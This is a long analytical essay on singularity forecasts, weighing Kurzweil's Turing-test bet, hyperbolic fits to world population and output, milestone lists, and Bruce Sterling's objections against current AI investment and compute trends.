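To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. A machine that seemed human, but slightly less so than all three people, would therefore fail. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one neutral, works out the remaining details. The rules require at least three trials in a session but do not set how many the computer must win.

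Many chatbots can pass for a person in a few minutes of casual chat, but fooling a determined judge for two hours is much harder. In 2014 the organisers of a shorter contest announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking and published a transcript of his own conversation with it. He did not claim to have won the bet, and he expected a long period of doubtful claims before a real pass.

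The bet was still open in September 2025, when forecasters on Metaculus gave an 85% probability that an AI would pass on these terms before 2030 (*Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, 2020). On a separate Metaculus question, about when an AI would first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, the median answer was April 2029, which implies only slightly better than even odds of a pass before 2030. That question had 174 forecasters, compared with 524 for the bet, and its test may be harder, but the difference suggests that the 85% depends a good deal on the details of the rules.

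If Kurzweil wins his bet, he will have shown that a machine can imitate a person for two hours. That would be impressive, but it falls short of human-level AI as most forecasters define it. The test may also require a machine that knows far more than any person to hide its knowledge, which has little to do with intelligence.

### Were the milestones well chosen?

Early in his 2005 book, Kurzweil charts the major turning points in the history of the universe, which get closer together as they approach the present. The physicist and business forecaster Theodore Modis recognised the data as his own. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he explained how he had assembled it and why nobody should rely on it too heavily.

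Modis had collected 302 events from a set of timelines and grouped them into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet. He assumed that all of them were equally important, and defined the importance of a milestone as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. If I is this constant importance and Δt the gap before the next milestone, the change is

ΔC = I/Δt.

A shorter gap between dates implies a greater change, so the acceleration depends on how closely the dates are spaced, and those dates were unreliable. Modis received one timeline without dates and added them himself. Another timeline consisted of his own guesses, and one source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class. Only one timeline had dates for the whole period.

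Modis fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to these points. On the exponential, the change grows by a constant factor from one milestone to the next, so the gaps shrink by a constant factor too, and infinitely many milestones fit into a finite time. This is hyperbolic growth in calendar time. The exponential put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then one every six days in 2022, and infinite change within a year after that. The logistic curve put the next milestones in 2033 and 2078. It fitted the past slightly better, though Modis called that a weak argument. The same 28 points are compatible with both runaway change in the early 2020s and a slowdown that began in the 1990s.

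Modis makes his most damaging point in an afterthought, where he notes that people remember recent events better than distant ones. An acquaintance, for example, had told him that he should have included Facebook. If we list more milestones from recent times simply because they are recent, the chart will show acceleration even if change has been steady. A defender of Kurzweil can reply that milestones cluster near the present in lists drawn up by authors in different disciplines. But those authors all wrote at about the same time, so they share whatever bias comes from looking back from the present.

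Modis is right about the chart, but Kurzweil does not use it to calculate 2045. The criticism undermines the claim that one law governs evolution, technology and everything between, but it does not affect the data on computer prices. Neither curve has fitted later events well. One implied infinite change in 2023, which did not happen. The AI systems of the early 2020s, if they count as a milestone, came about ten years too soon for the other, a logistic curve. Whether they count is a matter of taste, which lends some support to Modis's complaint.

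His forecasts for particular technologies have been less accurate. Modis argued that Internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States at 72% of the population, and that outside the United States and the European Union it would rise from 18% to about 33% over ten years and then pause. About nine in ten Americans are now online, and growth elsewhere did not pause. He also expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow at most eightfold from its level around 2012, when Intel's next big chip was due to have about three billion. Nvidia's H100, a different kind of processor released in 2022, has 80 billion. Modis set these ceilings far too low, though growth in these technologies may well level off one day.

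### Paul Allen's complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. They argued that the hardware would be useless without software to match. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they considered three sources for such software: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent to a brain that engineers create from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought scientists were unlikely to understand the brain well enough by 2045, because that would require neuroscience to accelerate massively and they saw progress slowing.

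They called the obstacle a "complexity brake". The closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons, so understanding it is "getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). If so, scanners could improve exponentially while our understanding of the brain improved slowly.

In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he was mocking, since he cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the book's arguments. One of those arguments bears on the complexity brake. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, but most of it is redundant. Kurzweil estimated that it compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes, and that only about half of that describes the brain. For instance, the genome specifies the basic wiring of the cerebellum once, and the growing brain repeats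 it billions of times. On this argument, researchers need to find only a limited number of designs and can ignore most of the variation that impressed Allen.

This answers the claim that the brain's design is endlessly complex, but a short set of instructions can still be very hard to understand. A biologist who has the whole genome cannot work out from it how people recognise faces. Kurzweil also wrote that a brain's complexity grows about a billionfold as it interacts with the world, so nearly all of what an adult brain contains comes from learning, and decoding the initial design would only be a start.

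The philosopher and programmer Lincoln Cannon argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. Cannon went further than Kurzweil, who thought that copying a brain without understanding its principles was possible in theory but unlikely to work in practice.

Since then, AI researchers have made most of their progress by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, a method that neither side emphasised. The training program is short, and the network picks up nearly everything else from the data, much as Kurzweil's argument about a compact genome and a long education would suggest. The people who build these networks cannot explain in any detail how the networks write a sonnet or find an error in a proof. So Allen and Greaves were wrong to hold that software this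 capable needs a prior science of human cognition, and the brake they described on neuroscience has had little effect on AI. Kurzweil was right that the software would come but mostly wrong about how, since the nanobots and the models of brain regions played almost no part.

The objection could still matter for abilities that machines lack. If some part of human intelligence does not emerge from more training, researchers may need to understand it before they can build it, and could then run into the difficulty Allen described. He and Greaves were disputing a forecast for 2045, which is nearly two decades away, so they could still be proved right about the date.

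### Is computing power the same as intelligence?

Kurzweil's calculation for 2045 treats computing power as intelligence. He writes that the "intelligence" created that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence, but he estimated only calculations per second. Modis objected that fast thinking is only one quality among many, and that the cleverest people are seldom the most creative or the most powerful. He also doubted that anyone would want so much computing, and compared this to drivers no longer demanding ever faster cars.

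Kurzweil's own book illustrates the problem. The particles in an ordinary one-kilogram stone are active enough to represent about 10⁴² calculations a second, far more than all human brains combined, but the stone does nothing useful with them. Kurzweil sensibly concludes that what matters is how well something organises its computation, but he does not apply this when he sets the date. A year's production of machines that together perform 10³⁵ calculations a second equals a billion times the intelligence of all humanity only if the machines use their computation at least as well as brains do. Kurzweil expected this because machines share knowledge instantly, remember accurately and always run at full capacity. But as AI Impacts points out, a machine can have some advantages over people without being better overall.

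Kurzweil's defenders, like Vinge's, can point to the success of ever larger training runs. The resulting systems could translate, write programs and solve hard mathematical problems, often without anyone having designed those abilities. Demand for computing has also continued, contrary to what Modis expected.

But ability grows much more slowly than computing power. If it grows with the logarithm of computing power, as in Vinge's half-joking formula, a billion times more computing raises ability by nine equal steps, one for each tenfold increase. Nine steps above the human level might or might not transform the world, because we can't tell from Kurzweil's billionfold figure how large each step would be.

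## Can a date be read from the long-run growth of population and output?

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published in *Science* a world population curve that goes to infinity on 13 November 2026, a day that has now passed. Other researchers have since fitted similar curves to population, economic output and lists of historical milestones, often getting dates between the late 2020s and the 2050s. These curves contain no data about AI. People cite them because they suggest that growth has been accelerating for thousands of years, in which case a singularity would continue that trend.

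### The formula of 1960

Von Foerster and his colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a hyperbola to them:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

Here N is the number of people alive and t is the year. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives the same constants. The formula typically differed from the estimates by about 7%, and the three researchers gave their date a margin of error of five and a half years. According to *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), they named the exact day as a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) says the researchers did not believe the population could become infinite.

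The table compares the formula with the actual population. The first four rows are for the years when the world reached three, four, five and six billion people, as listed by the physicists Johansen and Sornette in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001).

| Year | Actual population | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.8 billion |
| 1974 | 4.0 billion | 3.5 billion |
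| 1987 | 5.0 billion | 4.7 billion |
| 1999 | 6.0 billion | 6.6 billion |
| 2000 | 6.1 billion | 6.9 billion |
| 2020 | 7.8 billion | 27 billion |

For about thirty years the formula's figures were, if anything, too low. The historian Alan MacEachern, quoted in UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), notes that the formula did better than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s.

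Accounts differ on when the population diverged from the formula, because population growth slowed long before the population fell below the curve. Growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an essay by David Roodman (2020), then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.7% in 1968 and 2.1% in about 1980, when actual growth had already dropped to around 1.8%. The two growth rates therefore crossed in the 1970s. But by then the population was more than a tenth above the formula's figure, and the curve did not catch up until the mid-1990s. This is why *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* dates the divergence to the late 1970s and MacEachern to about 1993, while the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is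 it Really Coming?*, found the population still above the curve in 1994.

The fit failed because people had fewer children. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, explains that better medicine, hygiene and food production had driven much of the earlier growth by keeping more children alive. Families became smaller as child mortality fell, contraception spread and people moved to cities. Women had an average of about five children in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s. Von Foerster and his colleagues had wanted governments to halve the birth rate, and mentioned heavy taxes on large families as one method. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), though most of the world got there without such taxes. The United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion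 in 2084.

### More people, more ideas

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food and space. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people were different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at keeping itself alive. They did little more than suggest this, but in 1993 the economist Michael Kremer turned a similar idea into a model, which gave the hyperbola a credible theoretical basis.

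Let P be the population, A the level of technology and Y total output. Suppose that the amount of land is fixed, so that doubling the number of people less than doubles the harvest:

Y = AP^α, with α less than 1.

Suppose also, as Malthus did, that any gain in income leads to more surviving children until income per person is back at subsistence level. Y/P is then constant, so AP^(α−1) is constant too, and the population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology in percentage terms. Finally, suppose that each person is equally likely to have a useful idea and that everyone can copy it. Technology then grows at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people, gP, and we get

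dP/dt = [g/(1 − α)]P².

This is hyperbolic growth with the exponent b equal to 1, almost exactly what von Foerster had found. The result depends on the assumption about copying. Two farmers can't use the same field at once, but they can use the same method of crop rotation, so an idea is worth more when more people can use it.

Kremer tested the model on population estimates from a million years ago to 1960. One of his estimates of b was 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the larger regions had more advanced technology, with Eurasia and Africa together ranking first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This is suggestive, although the regions also differed in crops, animals and climate.

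Falling birth rates break this loop because higher output no longer produces more people, though more people still have more ideas. One explanation, from the economist Oded Galor, is that new technology makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and spend more on each. *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, an essay carried by SSC Podcast (2019), places this break in 1960. The number of researchers can keep rising for a while if a larger share of people go into research, but that share cannot exceed 100%.

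AI could restore the missing link between wealth and new ideas. If machines could do research, a richer economy could build more of them, and their ideas would make it richer still. A factory can also make computers much faster than parents can raise and educate a scientist. Even if this loop led to runaway growth, which is a separate question, the historical growth curve gives no date for it. The loop would restart when machines become able to do research, and past population figures don't show when that will be.

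### Fits to economic output

Roodman fitted a curve to gross world product, the total output of the world economy, because he considered it a better measure than population of the capacity to innovate. It also avoids an obvious difficulty, since output has slowed down much less than population. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), he used estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His model adds chance to the hyperbola. In each small step of time, output y grows at the rate

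sy^b + δ + a random shock,

where s and δ are constants, and δ mostly stands for things wearing out or people forgetting them. The shocks represent events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Because they build up over time, the model yields many possible histories instead of a single curve. In one simulated history, output became infinite before 3000 BCE, and in some others it still had not done so by 5000 CE.

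Roodman estimated b at 0.55. In his model, starting from actual output in 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. The probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. Davidson, in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, translates this into a forecast of finite growth, with a 50% chance that the world economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

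Roodman's figures don't justify that much confidence about the economy, because they assume the equation is right. The 16-year margin has the same limitation, since it measures only how precisely the data determine the median within this model. Roodman takes infinity as a sign of instability rather than a literal forecast. When he allowed growth to use up natural resources in a version of the model with several inputs, output rose sharply and then collapsed to zero.

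A commenter on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* found its result unsurprising, since an explosion follows from simple mathematics if we assume that innovation drives growth and that a larger population innovates more. The commenter is right, but the usual forecast of steady growth also depends on its assumptions. Roodman shows that in standard models, growth stays constant only if economists assume that some input, such as population or technology, grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. If every input depends on output, steady growth almost never occurs.

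### How far does the date move?

The dates below all come from fits to population or output.

| Fit | Date |
|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues: population | 2026 |
| *The End of Hyperbolic Growth*: population, refitted | 2030 |
| Johansen and Sornette: population, simple curve | 2078 |
| Johansen and Sornette: population, curve with oscillations | 2052 ± 10 |
| Roodman: output since 10,000 BCE | 2047 |
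| Roodman: output since 1 million BCE, figures for every year after 1950 | 2060 |
| Roodman: the same, figures for every tenth year after 1950 | 2041 |
| Roodman: population since 10,000 BCE | 2175 |

A short formula explains why the date is so unstable. If a quantity is currently growing at the rate g on a hyperbola with exponent b, the time left until infinity is

t∗ − t = 1/(bg).

Von Foerster's curve has b close to 1 and growth of about 1.5% in 1960, which leaves 67 years until its singularity. With growth of 1.8%, the date would have been 56 years away, in 2016. With growth of 1.5% but b = 0.85, it would have been 78 years away, in 2038. Historical population estimates are not precise enough to distinguish between values this close. The physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a date around 2100 also fits reasonably well if the power in von Foerster's formula is raised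 from 0.99 to 1.17.

By the same formula, Roodman's date requires growth well above the recent rate. To reach infinity 28 years after 2019 with b = 0.55, the economy had to be growing by about 6.5% a year already. But world output had taken 19 years to double, a growth rate of 3.7% a year. A simple hyperbola starting from that rate reaches infinity in about 2068. The gap has widened since 2019. A hyperbola that ends in 2047 requires output to grow by about 70% between 2019 and 2026, but it grew by roughly a fifth.

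Von Foerster and his colleagues thought their date was becoming more precise as data accumulated. They calculated that Napoleon could have predicted it to within 30 years, and that they could predict it to within ten. Roodman's results give less reason to expect that more data will make the date more precise. His median date was 2031 when he used only the data up to 2000, and 2047 when he used the data up to 2019, so 19 more years of data moved the date 16 years later.

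### Two thousand years of guesses

The early figures in these fits are mostly educated guesses. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates both Kremer and Roodman used, wrote that they had not "just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." One database gives a margin of error of 75% for the world population in the year 1, and 100% for 10,000 BCE. Published estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because scholars have often copied or adjusted each other's figures.

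Output is even harder to estimate. Roodman assumes that income was $400 per person in 10,000 BCE, at 1990 prices, and that for most dates before 1500 income per person rose and fell with population. A fit to output before 1500 is therefore largely another fit to population. Tying income to population also makes income per person fall slightly in the century of the Black Death, although historians think that survivors in Europe became better off. Estimates for dates before 10,000 BCE can be far worse. Roodman found that one published population estimate of half a million should have been nearly ten million on its author's own assumptions.

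These errors affect the date less than one might expect. Roodman reran his model with the oldest figures divided by about 2.7, then multiplied by the same factor, with smaller adjustments to later figures. The median date moved only to 2050 and 2043, respectively. But this test shifts the whole early series in one direction, so the series stays as smooth as before. When he replaced his output estimates with a series by the economist Bradford DeLong, using data only up to 2000, the date moved from 2031 to 2022. Our ignorance of the ancient world therefore adds roughly a decade of uncertainty to the date, even if the hyperbola is the right curve.

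### Can a slowdown confirm the forecast?

Johansen and Sornette tried to pin down the date by adding oscillations to the hyperbola. Physicists see such oscillations in materials that are about to break, where they become faster as the break approaches. A simple hyperbola had left the date uncertain. It captured the acceleration in population whether they set the date at 2030, 2040 or 2050, and when they estimated the date from the data instead, they got 2078.

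When the fitted curve included oscillations, the best fit gave 2056, though a second solution gave 2079. Johansen and Sornette then repeated the fit on eight versions of the data, adding or removing a few points at either end, and arrived at 2052, give or take ten years. This range excludes the version that stopped in 1970, which gave a significantly different result. The exclusion is awkward because a method for predicting a break should work on data from before it, and by their own reckoning 1970 was the last year before growth began to slow.

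They also fitted a similar curve to US share prices since 1790 and got a date of 2053. On that curve, the Dow Jones index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 40,000 in May 2024.

By 2001 population growth had been slowing for three decades, and Johansen and Sornette accepted this. They argued that friction and the finite size of the world always round off a singularity, so the slowdown was a sign that the transition had begun. Rounding that lasted for the eighty years before 2052 would take up only 4% of the two thousand years they studied. Real systems do behave like this, but the argument makes the forecast very hard to test, because both faster and slower population growth can be taken as evidence for it.

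*The End of Hyperbolic Growth* makes a prediction that is easier to check. It treats the singularity of 2030 as a peak, after which the world population should decline. The population is still growing by about 70 million a year, so growth would have to stop very abruptly for this to come true.

### Milestones that point to 2027 and 2029

Two more dates near 2030 come from lists of milestones. Around 2003 the Russian physicist Alexander Panov drew up a list of turning points from the origin of life to the information revolution. He did so independently of Theodore Modis, whose milestones Kurzweil used. The sociologist Andrey Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a hyperbola to both. He took the rate of change at each milestone to be one divided by the number of years until the next. For Modis's list, the best fit was approximately

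rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t).

For Panov's list, the constant was 1.9 and the date was 2027. Both curves explain about 99.9% of the variation in the data. Korotayev found this striking because Modis and Panov had no sources in common, and because von Foerster's formula for population also gives 2027.

The agreement is less impressive because any list in which each milestone is half as old as the one before, counting back from some date, gives a constant of 2. A milestone that is x years old is followed by the next after x/2 years, so the rate is 2/x, which is Korotayev's curve. The bias towards recent events that Modis described could produce such a list. The ages on Modis's list also range from ten billion years to five years, so even a 25% error in a typical gap hardly affects the fit.

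The date also depends on very few milestones. On a scale of millions of years, we cannot tell a singularity in 2029 from one in 2129, so almost all the information about the date comes from the end of the list. The last four gaps in Modis's list run from the Renaissance to the Industrial Revolution, then to the physics and inventions of about 1900, then to the transistor and nuclear energy around 1950, and finally to the Internet. With Korotayev's constant of 2.054, the gaps taken one at a time would put the singularity in 2106, 2032, 2003 and 2042. Dates this scattered can easily average out near 2030, so such an average doesn't mean much.

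Slides by Korotayev (2017), *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, also give a "Panov–Diakonov singularity" in 2004, from a calculation in which each phase of history is 2.67 times shorter than the last. Very similar milestones therefore give 2004 or 2027, depending on the method. Korotayev thinks the late 2020s are more likely to mark an inflection point, after which change will gradually slow down, and he does not expect an explosion at either date.

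### A few jumps can look like a smooth curve

In 2000 Robin Hanson, the economist who had questioned Vinge's argument, interpreted the same history differently. He modelled world output over two million years as a series of exponential growth modes, roughly corresponding to hunting, farming and industry. The growth rate was constant within each mode and about a hundred times higher than in the one before.

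Such jumps are easy to mistake for a hyperbola. Suppose an economy grows by 0.01% a year until it is a hundred times larger, then by 0.1% until it is a hundred times larger again, then by 1%, and so on. The first four stages last about 46,000, 4,600, 460 and 46 years. Each is a tenth as long as the last, so infinitely many stages would fit into about 51,000 years. The growth rate rises tenfold each time the economy grows a hundredfold, as it would on a hyperbola with b = 0.5, close to Roodman's estimate of 0.55. But if nobody makes the discovery that starts the fourth stage, growth stays at 1%, even though a hyperbola fitted to the first three stages would still give a date when output becomes infinite.

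We can tell the two readings apart by checking whether growth speeds up between the jumps. Roodman tested his model by fitting it only to the data before each point and measuring how surprising the next figure was. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulated histories, while output since 1990 was low compared with the simulations. In the United States, output per person has grown very steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7% a year. This looks more like one large jump followed by steady growth than like a smooth acceleration. Roodman acknowledges the model's failures but points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that the steadiness of the last two centuries might be temporary.

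On Hanson's reading, the economy could double in a matter of days if the next growth mode resembles the earlier ones. But three modes provide only two transitions from which to estimate the timing of a third, and Hanson only weakly suggested that it might come within the next century.

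## What did Bruce Sterling object to, and which objections still stand?

Bruce Sterling, an American science-fiction writer and critic of technology, thought that believers in the singularity trusted their curves too much. In a 2004 talk, he imagined them asking why anyone should bother to motivate voters or raise funds when they had "a mathematician's smooth line on a 2D graph". He argued that the singularity was a badly defined idea with the appeal of a religion. He later argued that nobody with money or power had any reason to bring one about. That last claim now looks wrong, but parts of his other objections still hold.

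Sterling helped create cyberpunk, a branch of science fiction about people living among computers and large corporations. His novel *Schismatrix* (1985) is about humans who have rebuilt themselves with machinery and genetic engineering, so his objections to the singularity did not come from a lack of imagination. He gave the talk *The Singularity* (2004) to the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. According to a summary by Stewart Brand (2004), a co-founder of the foundation, Sterling considered runaway technology a real threat as well as a fantasy that deserved mockery. "Human cognition becoming industrialized is something I actually worry about," he said. He praised Vernor Vinge for being "fruitfully mistaken" and largely sided with the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had urged researchers to give up certain dangerous lines of work.

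### Dividing by zero

Sterling's main logical objection was that anyone who leaves the "magic term 'intelligence'" undefined can easily "divide by zero and reach infinite exponential speed". The summary does not explain the mistake, but we can construct an example. Suppose a machine takes the same exam every year, and its score rises by five points a year from 50%. After ten years it gets everything right. If we measure its intelligence by the number of questions it answers per mistake, the figure starts at 2, reaches 4 after five years and 20 after nine, and is infinite in the tenth year, because the machine makes no mistakes and we are dividing by zero. The exam score rose by the same amount every year, so the explosion came entirely from the choice of unit.

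Anyone who extrapolates a curve of "intelligence" therefore has to explain why their unit is the right one, which Ray Kurzweil did not do when he treated calculations per second as intelligence. Vinge's forecast is less exposed to this objection because we can judge whether a machine surpasses people in every intellectual field by comparing the two, without a unit. Sterling discussed this approach in a talk at a symposium for Alan Turing's centenary. According to Weblogsky's *Are computers intelligent?*, the talk covered how Turing avoided the difficult task of defining thought. Turing replaced the question of whether machines think with the question of whether they can do what thinking beings do.

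The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, pointed out a weakness in Turing's approach in *One Half of a Manifesto* (2000). If a judge cannot tell a machine from a person, the machine may have become cleverer, or the person may have become more like a machine. Tasks with checkable results mostly avoid this problem, because changes in people don't affect whether, for example, a mathematical proof is valid.

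The idea of an intelligence explosion involves more than comparing machines with people. I. J. Good supposed that each machine would design a better one, but whether the gains grow or shrink depends on how we measure "better". Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring something definite, such as how many months an AI laboratory needs to halve the cost of training a given model. If that number keeps falling, progress is speeding up, however we define intelligence. Sterling's objection is a good one against plotting intelligence on a curve, but it does not affect forecasts about particular tasks or the speed of research.

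### The bomb, LSD and the virus

Sterling also looked for earlier events that resembled a singularity, and named the atomic bomb, LSD and computer viruses.

The atomic bomb arrived suddenly and seemed to open a new era. Sterling concluded that "Mr. Atom" turned out not to be our friend and blended in with our other tools and problems. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and most people rarely think about them. But a bomb contains a real runaway process. Each fission sets off more fissions, and the reaction keeps doubling until the explosion blows the fuel apart, after about a millionth of a second. The growth stops by itself, as critics of the singularity say such growth must, but only after releasing enough energy to destroy a city.

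Sterling said that LSD feels as if it changes the world, but that by 2004 it was "pretty much gone". (It has since returned to clinical trials as a treatment for anxiety.) He came back to the comparison in January 2026 in *State of the World 2026 with Bruce Sterling and Jon Lebkowsky* (2026), part of an annual discussion that he and Lebkowsky, also a writer, hold on the WELL, an early online community. He reported that professionals whose judgement he respected were excited about Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing software, and that some of them said they had "godlike powers now". The mood reminded him of the acid tests, the LSD parties that the novelist Ken Kesey held in the 1960s. He wrote that he did not believe acid was godlike, but that he was ready to believe Claude Code was like acid.

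Programmers can misjudge what AI does for them. In a trial by the research organisation METR in the first half of 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had actually taken 19% longer. Still, other people can check whether a program works by trying it, which they can't do with a vision. New Savanna's *The future of computer programming is here, and it’s fun* (2026) quotes the writer and programmer Paul Ford as saying that Claude Code suddenly became much better in November 2025. He had since been finishing side projects that had sat in folders for a decade or longer.

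Computer viruses multiply exponentially. In January 2003 a self-spreading program called Slammer at first doubled the number of infected machines every eight or nine seconds, and within ten minutes it had reached about 90% of the computers it could infect. It then had few computers left to infect, so its growth followed a logistic curve. The Internet recovered, and organisations now treat such attacks as a permanent cost.

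None of these three inventions can design its own successor. Slammer copied itself, but without changing. Good was writing about a technology that improves itself, so Sterling's examples show how people get used to a shock but are weak evidence about whether AI would keep accelerating. He also chose events that the world absorbed fairly easily. If he had started with farming and industry, the transitions in Robin Hanson's history of growth, his examples would have been evidence that the next transition could change how nearly everyone lives.

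### Who would pay for a singularity?

Sterling made his boldest claims in Edge (2013), an online magazine that had asked a group of thinkers what people should be worried about. He told readers not to worry about the singularity because it had "no business model" and "no major power group in our society is interested in provoking one". He was reassured that Kurzweil had just taken an ordinary engineering job at Google, because he thought a commercial company would not finance the end of the human era.

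The journalist George Dvorsky replied the same month in *Bruce Sterling Thinks Artificial Intelligence Has Jumped the Shark* (2013), arguing that businesses would want each step toward a singularity. He cited one AI researcher's estimate that companies could make about a trillion dollars by moving from keyword search to machines that answer questions. He expected armed forces to pay too, because the Pentagon would not let other countries get ahead, and scientists to keep working on the problem because it was unsolved. Sterling had written that "self-aware" machines were no closer than in the 1960s, but Dvorsky thought a singularity did not require them. He also quoted the journalist Kevin Drum, who wrote that if we never achieved true AI, it would be because the technology was beyond our reach, not because nobody saw a way to make money from it.

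Dvorsky's argument was better than his examples. He named share-trading computers and IBM's Watson, which had beaten the best players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as precursors, and he expected "highly specialized" systems to follow. But IBM struggled to sell Watson to hospitals and sold off its health business in 2022, while the largest investments went into general-purpose language models. Dvorsky also described the singularity as the development of systems that would eventually operate beyond human comprehension and control. Sterling had mocked the idea of a sudden end to the human era, so the two were partly arguing about different events, which tends to support Sterling's complaint about undefined terms.

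Dvorsky was right about the money, however. Anthropic said that after six months, Claude Code was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. Ford wrote that it earned $1 billion in those six months, which is more than Anthropic claimed. OpenAI's chief financial officer put that company's annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $400 billion on capital investment that year, much of it on AI data centres.

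An intelligence explosion, if one is possible, could begin even though, as Sterling could answer, these companies sell chatbots and coding help and nobody has yet bought a singularity. A company that sells a program for writing software can also give it to its own engineers, who use it to build the next version, so the feedback loop could begin as a by-product of ordinary sales. Drum made a similar point when he wrote that a singularity, if it happened, would be "a natural evolution of AI".

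A better defence of Sterling is that high revenue does not mean profit. OpenAI was still losing billions of dollars a year in 2025, and much of the investment in data centres will pay off only if demand keeps growing quickly. In his 2026 discussion with Lebkowsky, Sterling complained that American speculation about science had turned into stock-market speculation, with companies using repackaged science fiction to support bubbles. He said they sold the Mars colony and not the satellites. On this view, the singularity does have a business model, because the story attracts investors. That may well explain some of the share prices, but people who subscribe to a coding assistant are paying for something they can use the same day. If the bubble burst, progress would probably slow for some years, which would matter a great deal for a forecast of 2030 and much less for one of 2045.

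### Did anyone powerful want one?

Sterling's claim that no powerful group was interested was already doubtful in 2013. DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), had raised early money from the investor Peter Thiel, whom its founders met through the Singularity Summit conference. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, a year after Sterling's answer appeared. OpenAI is also trying to build AGI, and its stated mission is to make sure AGI benefits everyone. In 2025 Meta renamed its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs.

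None of these companies sets out to end the human era, so Sterling may still be right that nobody powerful wants the "cataclysm" he described. But competition can produce results that none of the competitors would choose. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which is one of the competitors, wrote in May 2026 that rivals in several countries were developing powerful technology "at breakneck speed". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, thought that a coordinated global slowdown would probably be good and that the existing situation was not ideal. He also described himself as "living through the singularity".

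In the 2026 discussion with Lebkowsky, Sterling gave an example of interest from China, a 91-page document in which a science forum in Tengchong set out ten visions for 2049. Artificial superintelligence came first, ahead of household robots and flying cars. Sterling did not think the scientists were joking, and called the document "a manifesto". Another participant searched for the forum's report and for evidence of its reported worldwide attendance but found neither, so the document is weak evidence of what powerful people in China want. Still, Sterling now took seriously the kind of ambition that he had earlier said nobody important had.

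In 2004 Sterling suggested commercialisation as one way to slow down a singularity. He reasoned that science would lose its prestige if scientists became mercenaries, though he thought this would still be dangerous. In AI, commercial competition has instead attracted more researchers and paid for much larger experiments.

### Was computing running away?

Sterling also wrote in 2013 that computer hardware was not "accelerating on any exponential runway beyond all hope of control". The clock speeds of processors had hardly risen since about 2005, but chips kept gaining transistors, and AI researchers learned to use many chips at once. Training the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 took about 5 × 10¹⁷ calculations. Outside estimates for GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵. That is about forty million times as many in ten and a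 half years, or a doubling about every five months.

This growth was exponential, and it had begun shortly before Sterling denied that any such growth was happening. His claim that it was not beyond control is more defensible. According to reported figures for GPT-4, each chip was roughly two hundred times faster at this work than in 2012, while OpenAI used about twelve thousand times as many chips and trained for about sixteen times as long. Most of the growth therefore came from spending more money. To sustain this pace, companies have to keep approving larger budgets and finding enough electricity, and they can decide to stop at any point.

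Sterling's hardware claim therefore depends on his claim about the business model. Training runs can keep growing this fast as long as larger models attract enough customers or investors. Otherwise, growth will slow towards the rate at which chips improve.

### Riches never properly absorbed

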